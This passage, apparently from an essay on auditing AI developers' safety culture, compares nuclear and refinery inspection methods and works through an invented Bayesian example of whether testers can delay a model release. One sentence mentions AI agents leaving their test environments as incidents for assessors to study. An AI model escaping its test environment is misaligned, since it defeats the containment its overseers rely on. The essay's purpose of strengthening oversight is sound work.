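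By the same reasoning, a company can't install a safety culture the way it installs a content filter. A reporting channel may work well at one developer and fail at another where managers punish the people who use it. Kroll and colleagues do recommend specific measures, such as senior safety posts and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who habitually find fault. But a company could reduce these to a formality too, by appointing a curmudgeon and ignoring her objections, so an assessor would have to find out what happened the last time she objected.

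### Which older methods transfer

Many of the inspectors' methods, such as following a single report through the company, would work at an AI developer with little change. Bel V's running log might work even better for METR's team than for visiting nuclear inspectors, because an embedded assessor sees the company on ordinary days. But a log based only on conversations with approved staff would leave out anyone the company preferred to keep away from the assessor.

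Surveys can compare teams within a company, but nobody can test them against outcomes across AI companies as Morrow and colleagues did across nuclear plants. With 63 plants, a correlation had to be stronger than about −0.25 to be statistically significant. The threshold for ten AI developers would be about −0.63, and the strongest correlation in the nuclear study was −0.45. The AI industry also has no long record of accidents. Assessors could study smaller events, such as agents leaving their test environments, but a company with good monitoring will detect more of these and may look worse than one that misses them.

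AI developers work too quickly for slower methods such as California's refinery assessments, which happen every five years. Between two assessments, a developer may release several models and reorganise the teams that tested them. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

Power can also be more concentrated at an AI company than at a refinery, where a unit operator may be able to shut down equipment. If three executives decide whether to release a model, a survey of 3,000 employees mostly measures the views of people who have no part in that decision. An assessor has to question the three executives and can't promise them anonymity. The panel that examined Commonwealth Bank is a better precedent than a climate survey because it looked closely at how senior managers challenged one another.

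Trade secrets limit what the public can learn, because AI companies worry that even a description of their working methods would help a rival. The same worry makes it hard to copy the American nuclear industry's practice of having operators assess one another. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the board and, in some cases, a regulator. This would work best if someone who reads the full report has the power to act on it.

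### Can staff delay a release?

If a developer says that its safety staff can delay a model's release, an assessor with wide access could test this claim in four ways.

The assessor starts with the policy, which gives the head of safety testing the power to delay any release. The assessor checks whether an executive can overrule her and whether anyone has to record it if that happens.

The release records for the past two years show two delays of more than a week, each after a tester objected. Both cost the company money, so they are stronger evidence of its safety culture than the policy is. The assessor should also ask for the objections that didn't lead to a delay. A record with no delays could have meant that nobody found a problem or that nobody dared to mention one.

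The assessor then interviews 15 randomly chosen testers in confidence. Five say that after the second delay, managers removed the tester who had pushed for it from work on the company's next big model. The five say they would now hesitate to object.

Finally, the assessor sits in on a release decision. A tester reports an odd result, and the executive in charge agrees to three more days of testing. That is encouraging, but the executive knew an outsider was watching, and three days is a short delay.

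The numbers in the table are invented but plausible, and start from a 50% chance that the claim is true. The second column gives the chance of seeing each piece of evidence if staff can delay a release in practice, and the third gives the chance if they can't.

| Evidence | If staff can | If staff can't | Chance the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gives them the power | 95% | 85% | 53% |
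| Two costly delays on record | 60% | 15% | 82% |
| Testers privately describe a penalty for objecting | 20% | 70% | 56% |
| Executive agrees to a delay in front of the assessor | 90% | 60% | 66% |

The calculation assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, which is only roughly true. Its final figure is less useful than the detail behind it. Staff apparently can delay a release, but a tester who does so may suffer for it, much as the workshop's technician did. The assessor should look at the work assignments, pay and promotions of both testers who objected. If the second tester asked for the move or got a promotion, the other testers may have misunderstood what happened.

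An assessor working under Apollo's terms could publish the testers' remarks only if the company confirmed them or those records supported them. Without the interviews, the same calculation gives 87%.
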